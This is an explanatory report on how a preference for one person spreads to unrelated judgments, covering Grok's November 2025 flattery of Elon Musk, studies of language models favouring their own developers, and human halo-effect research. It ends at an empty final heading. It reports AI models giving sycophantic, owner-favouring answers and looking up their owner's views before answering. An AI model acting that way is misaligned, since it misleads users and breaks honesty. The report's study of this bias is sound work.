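# How a narrow preference for one person spreads into judgments across unrelated domains

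## What does it mean for a preference about one person to spread?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can come to favour a particular person, rating them above others or picking them more often however the user words the question. The preference spreads when it also changes judgments that nobody meant it to affect and whose correct answers do not depend on it. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone affects judgments of their separate traits. Most research on how preferences spread in language models dates from 2025 and 2026.

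Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave a public example on 19 November 2025, when a user on X, the social network Musk owns, asked it whether Musk or the basketball player LeBron James was fitter. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*, Grok credited James with "raw athleticism" but put Musk ahead in "holistic fitness", saying that he works 80 to 100 hours a week. When the user told it to choose between them, Grok chose Musk.

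Other users asked Grok to compare Musk with other people. Grok preferred Musk to Albert Einstein, citing Musk's "applied smarts". In one reply about the boxer Mike Tyson, Grok conceded that Tyson would win a straight fight, but then said Musk would "hack the rules or deploy gadgets"; press summaries such as Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported this as a win for Musk. The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter than LeBron* (2025) reported that Grok had called Musk smarter than Leonardo da Vinci, but the reply it quoted made a weaker claim, placing Musk "among the top 10 minds in history", as a rival to Leonardo and Newton. When a user asked for only the name of the single greatest person in modern history, Grok gave Musk's.

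Several of these replies acknowledge the plain fact that James is the athlete or Tyson is the boxer, then change the standard to one on which running companies counts. They redefine fitness as stamina at the office and boxing as improvisation.

On 20 November Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to trick a model into producing output that its developer tried to prevent. The Daily Beast objected that many of the prompts were open-ended, and Engadget objected that Musk had not explained what was adversarial about such plain questions. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human* reports that Grok gave its reply about the top ten minds after Musk's post. Many of the replies disappeared from X. xAI gave no explanation and answered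 Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

### How a developer shapes a model's answers

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. In pre-training, the developer feeds it text, and the model repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, and its weights encode the patterns that helped it predict, including how people write about famous people.

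Later stages turn this predictor into an assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a typical sequence. After pre-training, the model went through "mid-training" on selected knowledge and skills. Then came supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores came from human feedback, automatic checks and other models acting as graders. A preference for a person could enter at any of these stages without anyone writing it down as a goal.

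Researchers who study spread mostly use "fine-tuning" in a narrower sense, to mean training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Changing every weight takes a lot of computing power, so many use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The weights of one layer form a grid of numbers, *W*. A LoRA leaves *W* unchanged, learns two thin grids, *B* and *A*, and adds their product, so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. If the thin grids are 8 numbers wide (a rank of 8), they have 65,536 entries in total, about 0.4 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model, which makes before-and-after comparisons easy. A small adapter can still have wide effects because it acts on everything that passes through the layer, whether or not the text resembles the training examples.

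A developer can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, through the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before the user's question. PolitiFact describes such prompts as instructions that tell the chatbot how to respond. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, reprints one of Grok's. The prompt opens "You are Grok 4 built by xAI", then lists tools and subscription plans, and warns that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about Grok's own identity. The model receives the system prompt in the same stream of text as earlier messages in the thread and any posts and web pages it retrieves by searching.

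### Why the Grok episode does not reveal its cause

Training, instructions and retrieved posts could each have produced the flattery, and xAI had problems with all three earlier in 2025. In February, users found a line in the system prompt telling Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had added it without asking anyone. The company reversed the change.

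In July the problem came from what Grok looked up. In *Grok* (2025), the independent researcher Simon Willison describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel", though nothing in the system prompt told it to do so. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok searched more widely and drew up a table of arguments on both sides. He guessed that the model connected "built by xAI" with the company's owner and looked for his views. xAI later gave much the same explanation and added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis". In a revised prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025), xAI also put some of the blame on the weights and promised "a fix to the underlying model".

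The causes can also combine. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that adding one line to the system prompt, telling a model that it was a competitor, reversed which company it associated more strongly with "good". Models told that they were Kingo, an invented system, favoured its invented maker, Ramp AI. No training text can have praised Ramp AI, so the prompt must have supplied the target of the preference. The tendency to favour one's own maker presumably came from training.

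The evidence from November is mixed. The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found the flattery only on X; the private chatbot answered that James had the better physique. If both versions ran on the same weights, this difference would suggest that the flattery came from the instructions or the posts on X. Outsiders cannot be sure the weights were the same, because from 1 to 14 November xAI had been sending early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users on X, on its website and in its apps.

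The published system prompt, which xAI had updated that week, also contained no obvious cause. It even included an instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs. But a published prompt is weak evidence about the prompt in use. After Grok's antisemitic outburst in July, Willison first suspected lines in the published prompt. The post-mortem from Grok's own account attributed the outburst to different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that line anywhere in the published history.

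The timing suggests that training is the explanation, since the replies began within days of the Grok 4.1 release. The new model was also more sycophantic by xAI's measure. The rate at which it went along with a wrong answer suggested by the user rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 and 0.23 for the two versions of 4.1. But that test measures agreement with the user, and a user who asks "Musk or James?" hasn't suggested an answer. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* described Grok as "seemingly" reprogrammed to worship Musk. That was a reasonable guess from the replies, but they would look the same if the change had been an accident.

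To separate the causes, someone would have to ask the same questions many times after each of three changes: removing the system prompt while keeping the weights fixed, then switching off search, then restoring the old weights. According to the July post-mortem, xAI ran roughly this sort of experiment on its instructions. In November, outsiders had screenshots that users had shared because they were funny, and the system's answers vary from one run to the next.

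### Three kinds of spread

In most of the November replies, the preference seems to spread across traits, so that the favoured person scores higher on qualities unrelated to the reason for the preference. The reply to "Who is fitter, Musk or James?" is an example, assuming that whatever tilted Grok towards Musk concerned his companies or his ownership of xAI rather than his physique.

Spread by association reaches things connected with a person, such as their companies, products, allies and opinions. To test whether a preference for Elon Musk spreads this way, one could ask a model which of two cars is safer when one is a Tesla and both have the same crash results. Gizmodo described a real case in which a user asked Grok about the theory that population decline brought down the Roman Empire. Grok agreed when the theory was credited to Musk, who does hold it, but rejected it when it was credited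 to Bill Gates.

A preference for Musk has spread beyond him if it shifts the model's answer to a question that neither mentions nor involves him, such as "Did population decline bring down the Roman Empire?" Grok's searches in July come close to this. The question about Israel did not mention Musk, and The Decoder reported similar look-ups for abortion and immigration, though not for the best type of mango. In those cases, the model visibly fetched Musk's opinions and used them. A shift would be more puzzling on subjects where the person has no known opinion and the model has looked nothing up. Researchers take that possibility seriously partly because of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

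### Spread and fair inference

Many of the conclusions people draw from a good opinion of someone are sensible. If a model learns that an engineer is careful, it has good reason to raise its estimate of her next design. It would be showing spread if it raised its estimate of her singing, because being a careful engineer is not evidence of singing well.

A preference about one person has spread when it changes answers that should be the same whoever is involved. The reasons Rome fell, for example, don't depend on who is discussing them. Researchers check for spread with a name-swap test, in which they ask the same question with only the person or company changed and compare the answers. In one such test, from *Value Leakage* (2026), models estimated the chance that an "AI bubble" would burst within five years, while the prompt mentioned the user's investment in one company or another. That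 choice of investment has no bearing on the overall market, but all three Claude models gave a lower chance when the company was Anthropic, which makes them. Two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 1.2 per cent higher when the company was Google.

Questions about a person's own traits need more care, because the correct answer to "How well does she sing?" depends on who she is. The replacement has to match the engineer in everything that affects singing, such as training and past performances, and differ only in whatever led to the preference. The question should also specify how the trait is measured. For example, "Who would run five kilometres faster?" asks about running speed rather than overall fitness, which people could judge in different ways.

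Opinions raise a similar difficulty, because who holds an opinion can be evidence for it. If a historian of late antiquity endorses a theory about Rome, a model can fairly take the theory more seriously. Neither Musk nor Gates is a historian, so replacing one with the other should not have changed Grok's answer.

### Preference without feelings

In this report, a model prefers one person to another if it consistently picks that person, or rates them higher, even when the wording, the order of the names and other irrelevant details change. A single reply is not enough to establish a preference, because replies vary so much. This measurement doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

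Finke and Casper (2026) make such a measurement for companies in *Corporate Loyalty*. They had 21 models discuss 206 negative news stories about AI firms, using 25 prompt templates, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. A model might score high because it is mild about everyone, or because a story is not very damaging. Their analysis therefore adjusts for the average effect of each model, story, template and grader, then estimates how much more favourable the models are when the story concerns their own developer. On their scale, 0 means no partiality, and 1 means that a company's models are wholly favourable to it and wholly unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models had the highest value, 0.148, but Finke and Casper say their experiment cannot show why.

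### Internal activity, directions and steering

Ratings show that a preference exists, but to learn how it might spread to other judgments, researchers look at the model's internal activity as it runs. The model turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, often several thousand, and every layer revises the list. These lists are the internal activity, which changes with every word even though the model's weights stay the same from one question to the next.

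A list of several thousand numbers can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction is a line in this space along which some quality varies, such as good versus bad. One simple way to find this direction, *v*, is to run the model on many pleasant and many unpleasant sentences, average the activity for each group, and subtract the unpleasant average from the pleasant one. A researcher can then calculate how far the activity for any new text lies along *v* to estimate roughly how "good" the text registers inside the model.

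A reading of this kind might only be a by-product. Steering tests whether the direction affects the model's judgments. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activity *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the push, and watches the output. If the push raises the model's ratings of a film, a stranger and a tax policy together, and a push of the same size in a random direction does not, then all three judgments depend on that one direction. A preference for one person that moved the activity in the same direction could therefore change the other judgments too.

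## What have experiments on people found?

Research on the halo effect in people began with military ratings. In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who named the effect, reported a suspiciously close correlation between ratings of different qualities. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, one judge scored 137 aviation cadets on the Army's rating scale, and the scores for intelligence correlated 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. When eight judges rated the same men, ratings of general ability as an officer correlated on average 0.67 with ratings of flying, a highly specialised skill.

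These correlations seem too high to reflect the cadets' actual traits. A clever cadet may well make a better leader, but there is little reason to expect him to have a much better physique. Random errors in the ratings would also weaken any real correlation. If 70 per cent of the variation in each set of scores reflected real differences between the cadets, and the rest was random error, a correlation of 0.51 between the ratings for intelligence and physique would require a correlation of 0.73 between the traits themselves (0.51 divided by 0.7). A judge who liked some cadets more than others, and marked them up or down on everything, would produce such figures far more easily.

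Even so, a correlation cannot prove that one judgment influenced another. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that the traits may really go together, or the rater's standards for them may overlap. Their example is a football player who likes men with a hearty manner and finds brawny men good-looking. If hearty men are often brawny, his ratings of likability and looks will correlate even though he judges each separately. To rule out both explanations, an experimenter has to change one thing about a person and keep the rest the same.

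### Attractive faces

Dion, Berscheid and Walster (1972), in *What Is Beautiful Is Good*, showed university students yearbook photographs of people whom other judges had rated as attractive, average-looking or unattractive. The sample was small, with 30 men and 30 women according to an online study note titled *Dion et al. (1972)*. The students thought attractive people had more desirable personalities and expected them to do better in most areas of adult life, including occupational prestige and personal happiness. The pattern held whether students were judging their own sex or the other.

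Eagly and colleagues (1991) later pooled the results of many such experiments and found a moderate average effect that varied by trait. By convention, a moderate effect is about half a standard deviation, which would put the average rating of an attractive person above roughly 69 per cent of the ratings of unattractive people. Attractiveness affected ratings of social competence most. It had less effect on ratings of intellectual competence, adjustment and forcefulness, and almost none on ratings of integrity and concern for others. In *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness*, Dion (1990) similarly concluded from the research that followed her own experiment that looks mainly affect beliefs about how socially skilled and at ease a person is.

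*Don't Judge a Book by Its Cover, Revisited* describes another limit of the halo effect. The researchers filmed 118 women reading a weather forecast, then had 118 judges rate the women's traits, values and looks. The judges credited the more attractive women with more desirable traits, but their guesses about the women's values did not vary with attractiveness. A researcher could therefore miss the effect by asking only about integrity or values, or exaggerate its reach by asking only about social skill.

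Feingold (1992) compared people's beliefs about good-looking people with measurements of them, and found that little of the stereotype was accurate. The real links between looks and personality or mental ability were mostly trivial.

In experiments where students see only a photograph of a person, they have no other information to judge from. Nisbett and Wilson regard these experiments as evidence for a weak version of the halo effect, in which people use a general impression to guess at qualities they know nothing about. In the strong version, the impression changes their judgment even when they have enough information to judge a quality independently.

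### One instructor in two interviews

Nisbett and Wilson tested the strong version on 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan. Each student watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a pronounced accent. He answered the same questions in both. In the warm interview he welcomed class discussion and said students seemed to like the papers he set. In the cold interview he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because otherwise "you can't trust them to do the reading". Half the students saw each interview. They then said how much they would like him as a teacher, and rated his looks, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

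On an eight-point scale, liking averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students in the warm group found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most in the cold group found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. Both groups could see and hear him, so they did not have to guess at these traits.

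This result supports the strong version only if the instructor looked and sounded the same in both interviews. He might have smiled more while playing the warm teacher. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms nearly the same in both. But without sound, the students could not judge whether he softened his accent in the warm interview, so the finding about his accent is less certain.

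The check was also small, with only 34 students. Psychologists often report a *t* value, the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Values above about 2 seldom arise by chance. For ratings of looks, the main experiment gave a *t* of 4.71. If visible behaviour had caused all of that difference, a check with 34 students in two equal groups should have given a *t* of about 2.5, but the actual value was below 1. Visible behaviour such as smiling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could explain some of it.

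Other researchers avoided this problem by changing only what people believed about someone. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, students who had heard that a lecturer was warm rated him as a more effective teacher, more humorous and less irritable than students who had heard that he was cold. Introducing him as a professor of physical education instead of social psychology made no difference. *What is good is beautiful (and what isn't, isn't)* (He and colleagues, 2022) found that information about people's moral character changed how attractive their faces seemed, and concludes that beliefs about goodness and beauty influence each other in both directions. The pooled results from Eagly and colleagues suggest that beauty has the weaker influence, since looks barely affected ratings of integrity.

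### What the students believed about their own ratings

Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the students who had heard the interviews whether their liking for the instructor had affected their ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent. Most said it had not. The rest were as likely to think it had lowered their ratings as raised them.

Another 56 students answered the reverse question, whether those three qualities had affected how much they liked him. The warm group gave mixed answers. The cold group said, on balance, that all three had made them like him less. These students seemed to have the influence backwards, because the experimenters had changed how likable he was, and the ratings of his looks, mannerisms and accent had changed with it. When questioned further, most students still denied that their liking for him had affected their ratings. One said, "Before he even began talking, I made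 my judgment about his appearance."

The cold group may have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that his accent and mannerisms might have been unattractive in themselves and made everyone like him less, in which case the warm group was wrong to think they had no effect. Each student had also seen only one interview, so they couldn't compare their ratings with the ones they would have given after the other. They gave a plausible cause when asked for one, because irritating mannerisms usually do make a person less likable.

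The experiment gives good reason to distrust people who say their opinion of someone has not affected their judgment. Nisbett and Wilson therefore think that rules on blind review and conflicts of interest should guard against honest people as well as corrupt ones.

### From a person to their work and products

A good impression of a person can also spread to something they have made. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1974 experiment in which Landy and Sigall asked male college students to evaluate an essay. The students rated it substantially higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had. The difference was especially large when the essay was poor. As in the experiment with the Belgian instructor, the students had everything they needed to judge the essay for themselves.

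Elon Musk's politics provide a much larger case, though a harder one to interpret. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) used monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid vehicles in US counties from March 2020 to April 2025. It compared counties with more and fewer Democratic voters before and after October 2022, when Musk completed his purchase of Twitter, now X. In NBC polls between August 2021 and March 2025, the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28 to 92 per cent, while the share of Republicans with a positive view rose from 30 to 75 per cent.

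Comparing Democratic and Republican counties removes the effect of anything that put off Democrats and Republicans equally, such as Tesla's ageing models. But Democratic counties had already been moving towards Tesla faster than Republican ones before October 2022, and the comparison does not remove that difference in trend. Gillingham and colleagues dealt with this in two ways.

First, they assumed that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line. They compared an imaginary county where everyone voted Democratic with one where everyone voted Republican. Before October 2022, the Democratic county's monthly Tesla sales were gaining on the Republican county's by about 0.15 cars per 10,000 registered vehicles each month. Afterwards they lost ground by about 0.05 a month, a change in slope of roughly 0.195. If Republicans did not react to Musk's politics at all, the monthly shortfall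 in a real county is

0.195 × months since October 2022 × Democratic share of the vote × registered vehicles ÷ 10,000.

People in a county with 100,000 vehicles and a 60 per cent Democratic vote would therefore be buying about 28 fewer Teslas a month after two years. Sales of other electric and hybrid vehicles sped up by almost the same amount, 0.191, which suggests most of the lost buyers chose a rival car.

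The other method tracked the gap between sales of Teslas and those rivals. Each buyer who switches from Tesla to a rival changes the gap by two, so Gillingham and colleagues halved the change. This method assumes that, without Musk's politics, tastes for Teslas relative to other electric and hybrid cars would have changed in the same way among Democrats and Republicans. It does not require a straight-line trend.

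The two methods gave estimates of 1.02 million and 1.26 million lost sales by April 2025, equal to 67 and 83 per cent of the Teslas sold over the period. Industry analysts were sceptical, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025), which noted that Tesla's annual US sales peaked at about 671,000 in 2023. The estimates imply that the company would otherwise have sold around a million cars a year. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have made that many. But the estimates could also be too high if Democrats, who buy more electric cars, were quicker to switch to competitors' improved models for reasons unrelated to Musk's politics. The evidence that his politics drove Democrats away from Tesla is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of lost sales.

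Lost sales don't necessarily mean that people think the cars are worse. Gillingham and colleagues mention a bumper sticker reading "I bought this car before I knew Elon was crazy", which makes no complaint about the car. They also cite a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 71 per cent of Democratic voters said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not own a Tesla or would not consider one. These voters openly named Musk as a reason, unlike the Michigan students, who denied that their opinion of the instructor had affected their ratings.

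Someone who refuses to buy a Tesla because they don't want to give Musk money, or be seen driving his company's car, is protesting deliberately, for a reason that does depend on him. Their dislike of Musk would have spread if they also came to believe that Teslas brake badly or do poorly in crash tests. Both could happen at once, and the Michigan results suggest that the person might not notice that their beliefs about the car had changed.

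If admiration for Musk improved people's opinion of his cars, Republican purchases might have risen as he became more popular with them. Gillingham and colleagues found no sign of an unusual rise in strongly Republican counties. In the YouGov poll, only 3 per cent of Republican voters said Musk was a reason to own or consider a Tesla, and 7 per cent said he was a reason not to. This evidence is inconclusive because Republicans are much less interested in electric cars to begin with, so some could have come to think more highly of Teslas and still not wanted one. A name-swap test with identical crash results would measure opinions of the cars more directly.

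### Political allies as advisers on shapes

Liking someone's politics can also affect how people judge that person's skill at an unrelated task. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". There was no rule for sorting the shapes, so participants were right only about half the time, although they thought they could learn a rule by trial and error.

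In the learning stage, participants alternated between judging shapes and agreeing or disagreeing with political statements, such as whether a lower voting age would interest young people in politics. After each answer they saw the response of one of four advisers, and on the shape questions they also learned whether the adviser was right. Each adviser was a computer program represented by a picture of an animal, though participants believed the advisers were people who had taken part earlier. Two advisers agreed with the participant on 80 per cent of the political statements, and the other two on 20 per cent. Within each pair, one was right about 80 per cent of the shapes and the other about 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

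Participants then rated the advisers' skill and went on to 120 new shapes. For each shape they gave an answer, chose which of two advisers to consult, and could change their answer after seeing the adviser's. The researchers had told them that a bonus of $2.50 to $7.50 depended on their performance, so they had reason to choose well. Everyone who finished actually received $5.

Marks and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 97 and then 101 people completing it. Participants with no preference would have consulted each adviser 25 per cent of the time.

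| Adviser | Share of choices, first run | Share of choices, second run | Rated skill out of 100, first run | Rated skill out of 100, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared politics, 80% correct | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Shared politics, 50% correct | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Different politics, 80% correct | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Different politics, 50% correct | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Participants rated accurate advisers above inaccurate ones with the same politics. But in both runs, they rated the political ally who was guessing as better at shapes than the opponent who was usually right. In the first run, they also consulted that ally more often than the accurate opponent. The second run showed a similar tendency, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The evidence that politics distorted their view of skill is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led them to choose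 the worse adviser.

All four advisers agreed with the participants on about half the shapes, and in the second run Marks and colleagues set the figure at exactly half, so agreement about shapes alone does not explain why the allies seemed skilled. A bigger limitation is that only people who could reliably tell which advisers shared their politics went on to the final stage. This requirement excluded 57 of 154 people in the first run and 85 of 186 in the second. The effect may be weaker among people who pay less attention to politics.

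Political agreement also affected participants' own answers. In the first run, when an inaccurate adviser disagreed with them about a shape, they changed their answer 57 per cent of the time if the adviser was an ally and 42 per cent if the adviser was an opponent. A statistical analysis suggested that participants deferred to allies because they thought them more skilled.

### Judgments where the person is absent

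None of these studies tests whether liking one person changes views on topics that don't involve that person. The shape judgments come closest, since politics had no bearing on whether a shape was a blap, but participants changed their answers after seeing what the adviser thought. In the other studies, the Michigan students were rating the instructor himself, Landy and Sigall's students believed they knew who had written the essay, and Tesla's customers knew who ran the company.

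An experimenter could test this by adding a step to the Michigan design. After watching the warm or cold instructor, students would mark a stranger's essay or answer a question about Roman history, tasks unrelated to the instructor. Another group would need to watch something equally pleasant with no one in it to like, because a good mood alone might make students more generous to the stranger.

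## Why does it happen in people, and when is it a mistake?

Suppose a manager rates an employee, Maria, on her speaking, writing and leadership, and gives her three similar scores. Maria may be equally good at all three. If she isn't, psychologists have four main explanations for why the scores are similar.

### Four explanations

The manager's general impression of Maria may affect every rating. If so, liking her or thinking well of her overall should lead him to rate each quality a little higher, even those he can observe directly. Anything that improves his opinion of her should raise all her scores, whether or not it has to do with her work.

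Alternatively, one salient trait may affect how people judge the others. Maria gives a brilliant presentation, and the manager's high opinion of her speaking raises his scores for her writing and leadership. The influence runs only from the salient trait to the others, so a better presentation should raise all three scores, but a better report should raise only the writing score.

The manager may also fail to tell the traits apart. If he has only a vague idea of the difference between speaking well and leading well, he may count one lively meeting as evidence of both, even if he doesn't like Maria. In that case, the scores should be closest for similar traits, and clearer definitions should make the scores differ more.

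Sebastiano Fisicaro and Charles Lance compared these three explanations in 1990. Implicit personality theory adds a fourth, that people hold beliefs about which traits go together. A manager who has heard Maria speak confidently but never seen her lead may assume she leads well because he believes confident speakers make good leaders. Her scores should rise only for the traits he associates with confidence, and most where he has seen or remembers little. Memory may matter less than this suggests, because Tallarigo found in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations* that delaying ratings had few strong effects.

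Most of the direct comparisons favour the general impression. Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro found that it accounted for errors in ratings better than a salient trait or a failure to tell traits apart. In *A Test of the Context Dependency of 3 Causal-Models*, Lance, LaPointe and Stewart (1994) then designed rating conditions to favour each of the three explanations. A general impression still influenced ratings in the conditions meant to favour the other two, and they concluded that the halo effect is a single phenomenon.

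Other findings are too uneven for a general impression to explain alone. If it raised every rating equally, good looks would improve ratings of integrity as much as ratings of social skill, and Eagly and colleagues found that they don't. Kelley (1950), in *The warm cold variable*, made a similar point about an experiment in which Solomon Asch read people a list of adjectives describing someone and asked them what the person was like. Replacing "cold" with "warm" changed their overall impression of the person but did not improve every trait. Ian Dennis, a psychologist at Oxford Brookes University, analysed grades that pairs of markers had given independently to undergraduate projects. Different grades for the same section were more closely correlated than grades for different sections, so the markers' opinion of the whole project could not explain everything.

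A general impression of someone probably contributes to most halo effects, while beliefs about particular traits make some effects larger than others. The general impression also better explains the effect when people judge something they can observe directly, as Nisbett and Wilson's students did.

### How liking passes to other people and things

Liking for a person can also spread to that person's friends, company or products. The psychologist Fritz Heider explained this with balance theory, which he set out in a 1958 book. Among any three people or things, the theory treats the relation between each pair as positive or negative. Making or owning something counts as positive, just as liking does. The three relations balance if multiplying their signs gives a plus. For example, if Ann likes Ben (+) and Ben designed a car (+), balance requires Ann to like the car (+). If she dislikes it,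 the signs multiply to a minus and she feels tension, which she can relieve by coming to like the car, liking Ben less, or deciding that Ben had little to do with the design.

Balance theory also predicts that dislike can produce liking. If Ann dislikes Ben and Ben dislikes Carol, Ann should like Carol, because two minuses and a plus multiply to a plus.

Walther (2002), in *Guilty by Mere Association*, proposed a simpler mechanism in which liking passes between people who merely appear together. In her example, Mary sees two strangers, Peter and Paul, together at a conference. Later she sees Paul talking to Marc, whom she dislikes. Mary now likes both Paul and Peter less, although she has never seen Peter with Marc. Walther calls this the spreading attitude effect.

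To test it, she had 40 students at the University of Heidelberg rate 90 photographs of men's faces from −100 to 100. For each student, a computer picked out some faces the student felt neutral about and some the student strongly liked. It showed one neutral face (call him Peter) with another (Paul) five times, then showed Paul with a liked face five times. Two other neutral faces went through the same steps, except that the second appeared with a neutral face instead of a liked one. When the students rated everyone again, Paul's rating had risen relative to his counterpart's. Peter's had too, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

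In four further experiments, Walther found that:

- Disliked faces lowered the ratings in the same way.
- Showing the faces alone several more times did not undo the effect.
- The effect also ran forwards. When Paul appeared with a liked or disliked face first and with a new stranger afterwards, students' ratings of the stranger changed too.
- The effect was stronger when students had to keep an eight-digit number in mind. For liked faces it was 0.81 standard deviations with the number and 0.31 without it.

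Each experiment had 20 to 53 students, and several individual results were weak. Pooling all five gave a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.63.

The result with the eight-digit number suggests that this kind of spread needs little deliberate thought. Walther also thought it happened without awareness, since hardly any of the students could say which faces had appeared together. Later research makes that doubtful, because people who remember the pairings tend to show stronger effects, and the evidence for effects without awareness depends on how strictly researchers define awareness. Psychologists still disagree about how pairing changes liking, and Walther, Weil and Düsing discuss four competing accounts in *The Role of Evaluative Conditioning in Attitude Formation*.

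Balance theory and mere association make opposite predictions when the connection is hostile. Suppose Mary dislikes Marc and keeps seeing Peter with him because the two men are rivals. Balance theory predicts that she will like Peter more because he is Marc's enemy, while mere association predicts that she will like him less. Walther's students learned nothing about how the men in the photographs felt about one another. If they assumed that men who appeared together were friends, balance theory would also predict Walther's results.

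Her students had no good reason to change their ratings of Peter, because the computer had paired the faces at random. Outside the laboratory, people choose their friends, so learning that Peter's closest friend is a swindler may be a fair reason to trust him slightly less.

### True and illusory halo

Ratings of a single person's traits raise the same difficulty. In 1981 the psychologist William Cooper distinguished true halo, the correlation that traits really have among the people being rated, from illusory halo, the extra correlation that the rater adds. Beckwith, Kassarjian and Lehmann point out in *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* that the two are hard to separate. Thorndike's figures for the cadets cannot be split into true and illusory halo because nobody had independently measured the cadets' leadership or character.

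A worked example shows what a rater can add. Suppose that diligence and writing skill truly correlate at 0.3 among a company's employees. A manager rates both, but each rating also includes a share, *h*, of his general impression of the employee:

rating of diligence = *D* + *hG*

rating of writing = *W* + *hG*

Here *D* and *W* are the employee's true levels on the two traits, and *G* is the impression. To keep the sums simple, suppose all three have a variance (a measure of how widely scores differ) of 1 and the impression is unrelated to either trait.

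A correlation is the amount two scores vary together, called the covariance, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The true traits contribute 0.3 to the covariance. The impression appears in both ratings, so it contributes *h* × *h*, or *h*². Each rating has a variance of 1 + *h*², made up of 1 from the trait and *h*² from the impression. Since both ratings have the same variance, the product of their standard deviations is also 1 + *h*², and the observed correlation is

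*r* = (0.3 + *h*²) ÷ (1 + *h*²).

If the manager adds half of his impression to each rating, *h* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.55 ÷ 1.25, or 0.44. If he adds all of it, *r* rises to 0.65.

Someone who saw only the correlation of 0.44 could not tell what caused it. The traits themselves might correlate at 0.44, with no error in the ratings. Or diligence might be a salient trait, and the manager might add a sixth of it to his rating of writing without having any general impression, which would also give 0.44.

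Random error weakens the observed correlation. Suppose it adds 0.25 to the variance of each rating, while *h* stays at 0.5.

| True correlation | Observed, with the impression only | Observed, with the impression and random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

In the bottom row, the manager has added just as much of his impression to the ratings as in the row above. But the ratings correlate less than the traits do, which makes it look as if he had separated the traits too sharply.

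This pattern appeared in real ratings. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds (1988) had people rate videotaped performances in which the true correlations varied widely. The raters overestimated the correlation only when the true one was small. Lance, Fisicaro and LaPointe (1990) reanalysed those ratings and found support for the idea that inaccurate scores can obscure a real halo effect.

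In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Murphy, Jako and Anhalt conclude that every major part of the traditional view of halo error was wrong or problematic, including the assumptions that such errors are common and harmful. They recommend that applied researchers stop using correlations to measure the halo effect for the time being. More recent work gives some support to the doubt about how common the errors are. Eckes and Jin (2022) looked for illusory halo in two sets of writing scores, and in one of them identified just three raters who may have been subject to it.

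Correlations are an even poorer guide to favouritism towards one person. A teacher might rate 30 pupils fairly on two traits, except that she raises both of her favourite's scores by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil into about the top 2 per cent. If the traits truly correlate at 0.3, her ratings will correlate at about 0.38. Nobody would notice that increase, because chance often moves a correlation by 0.17 in a class of 30. A name-swap test would be more likely to detect her favouritism.

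### What reduces the effect

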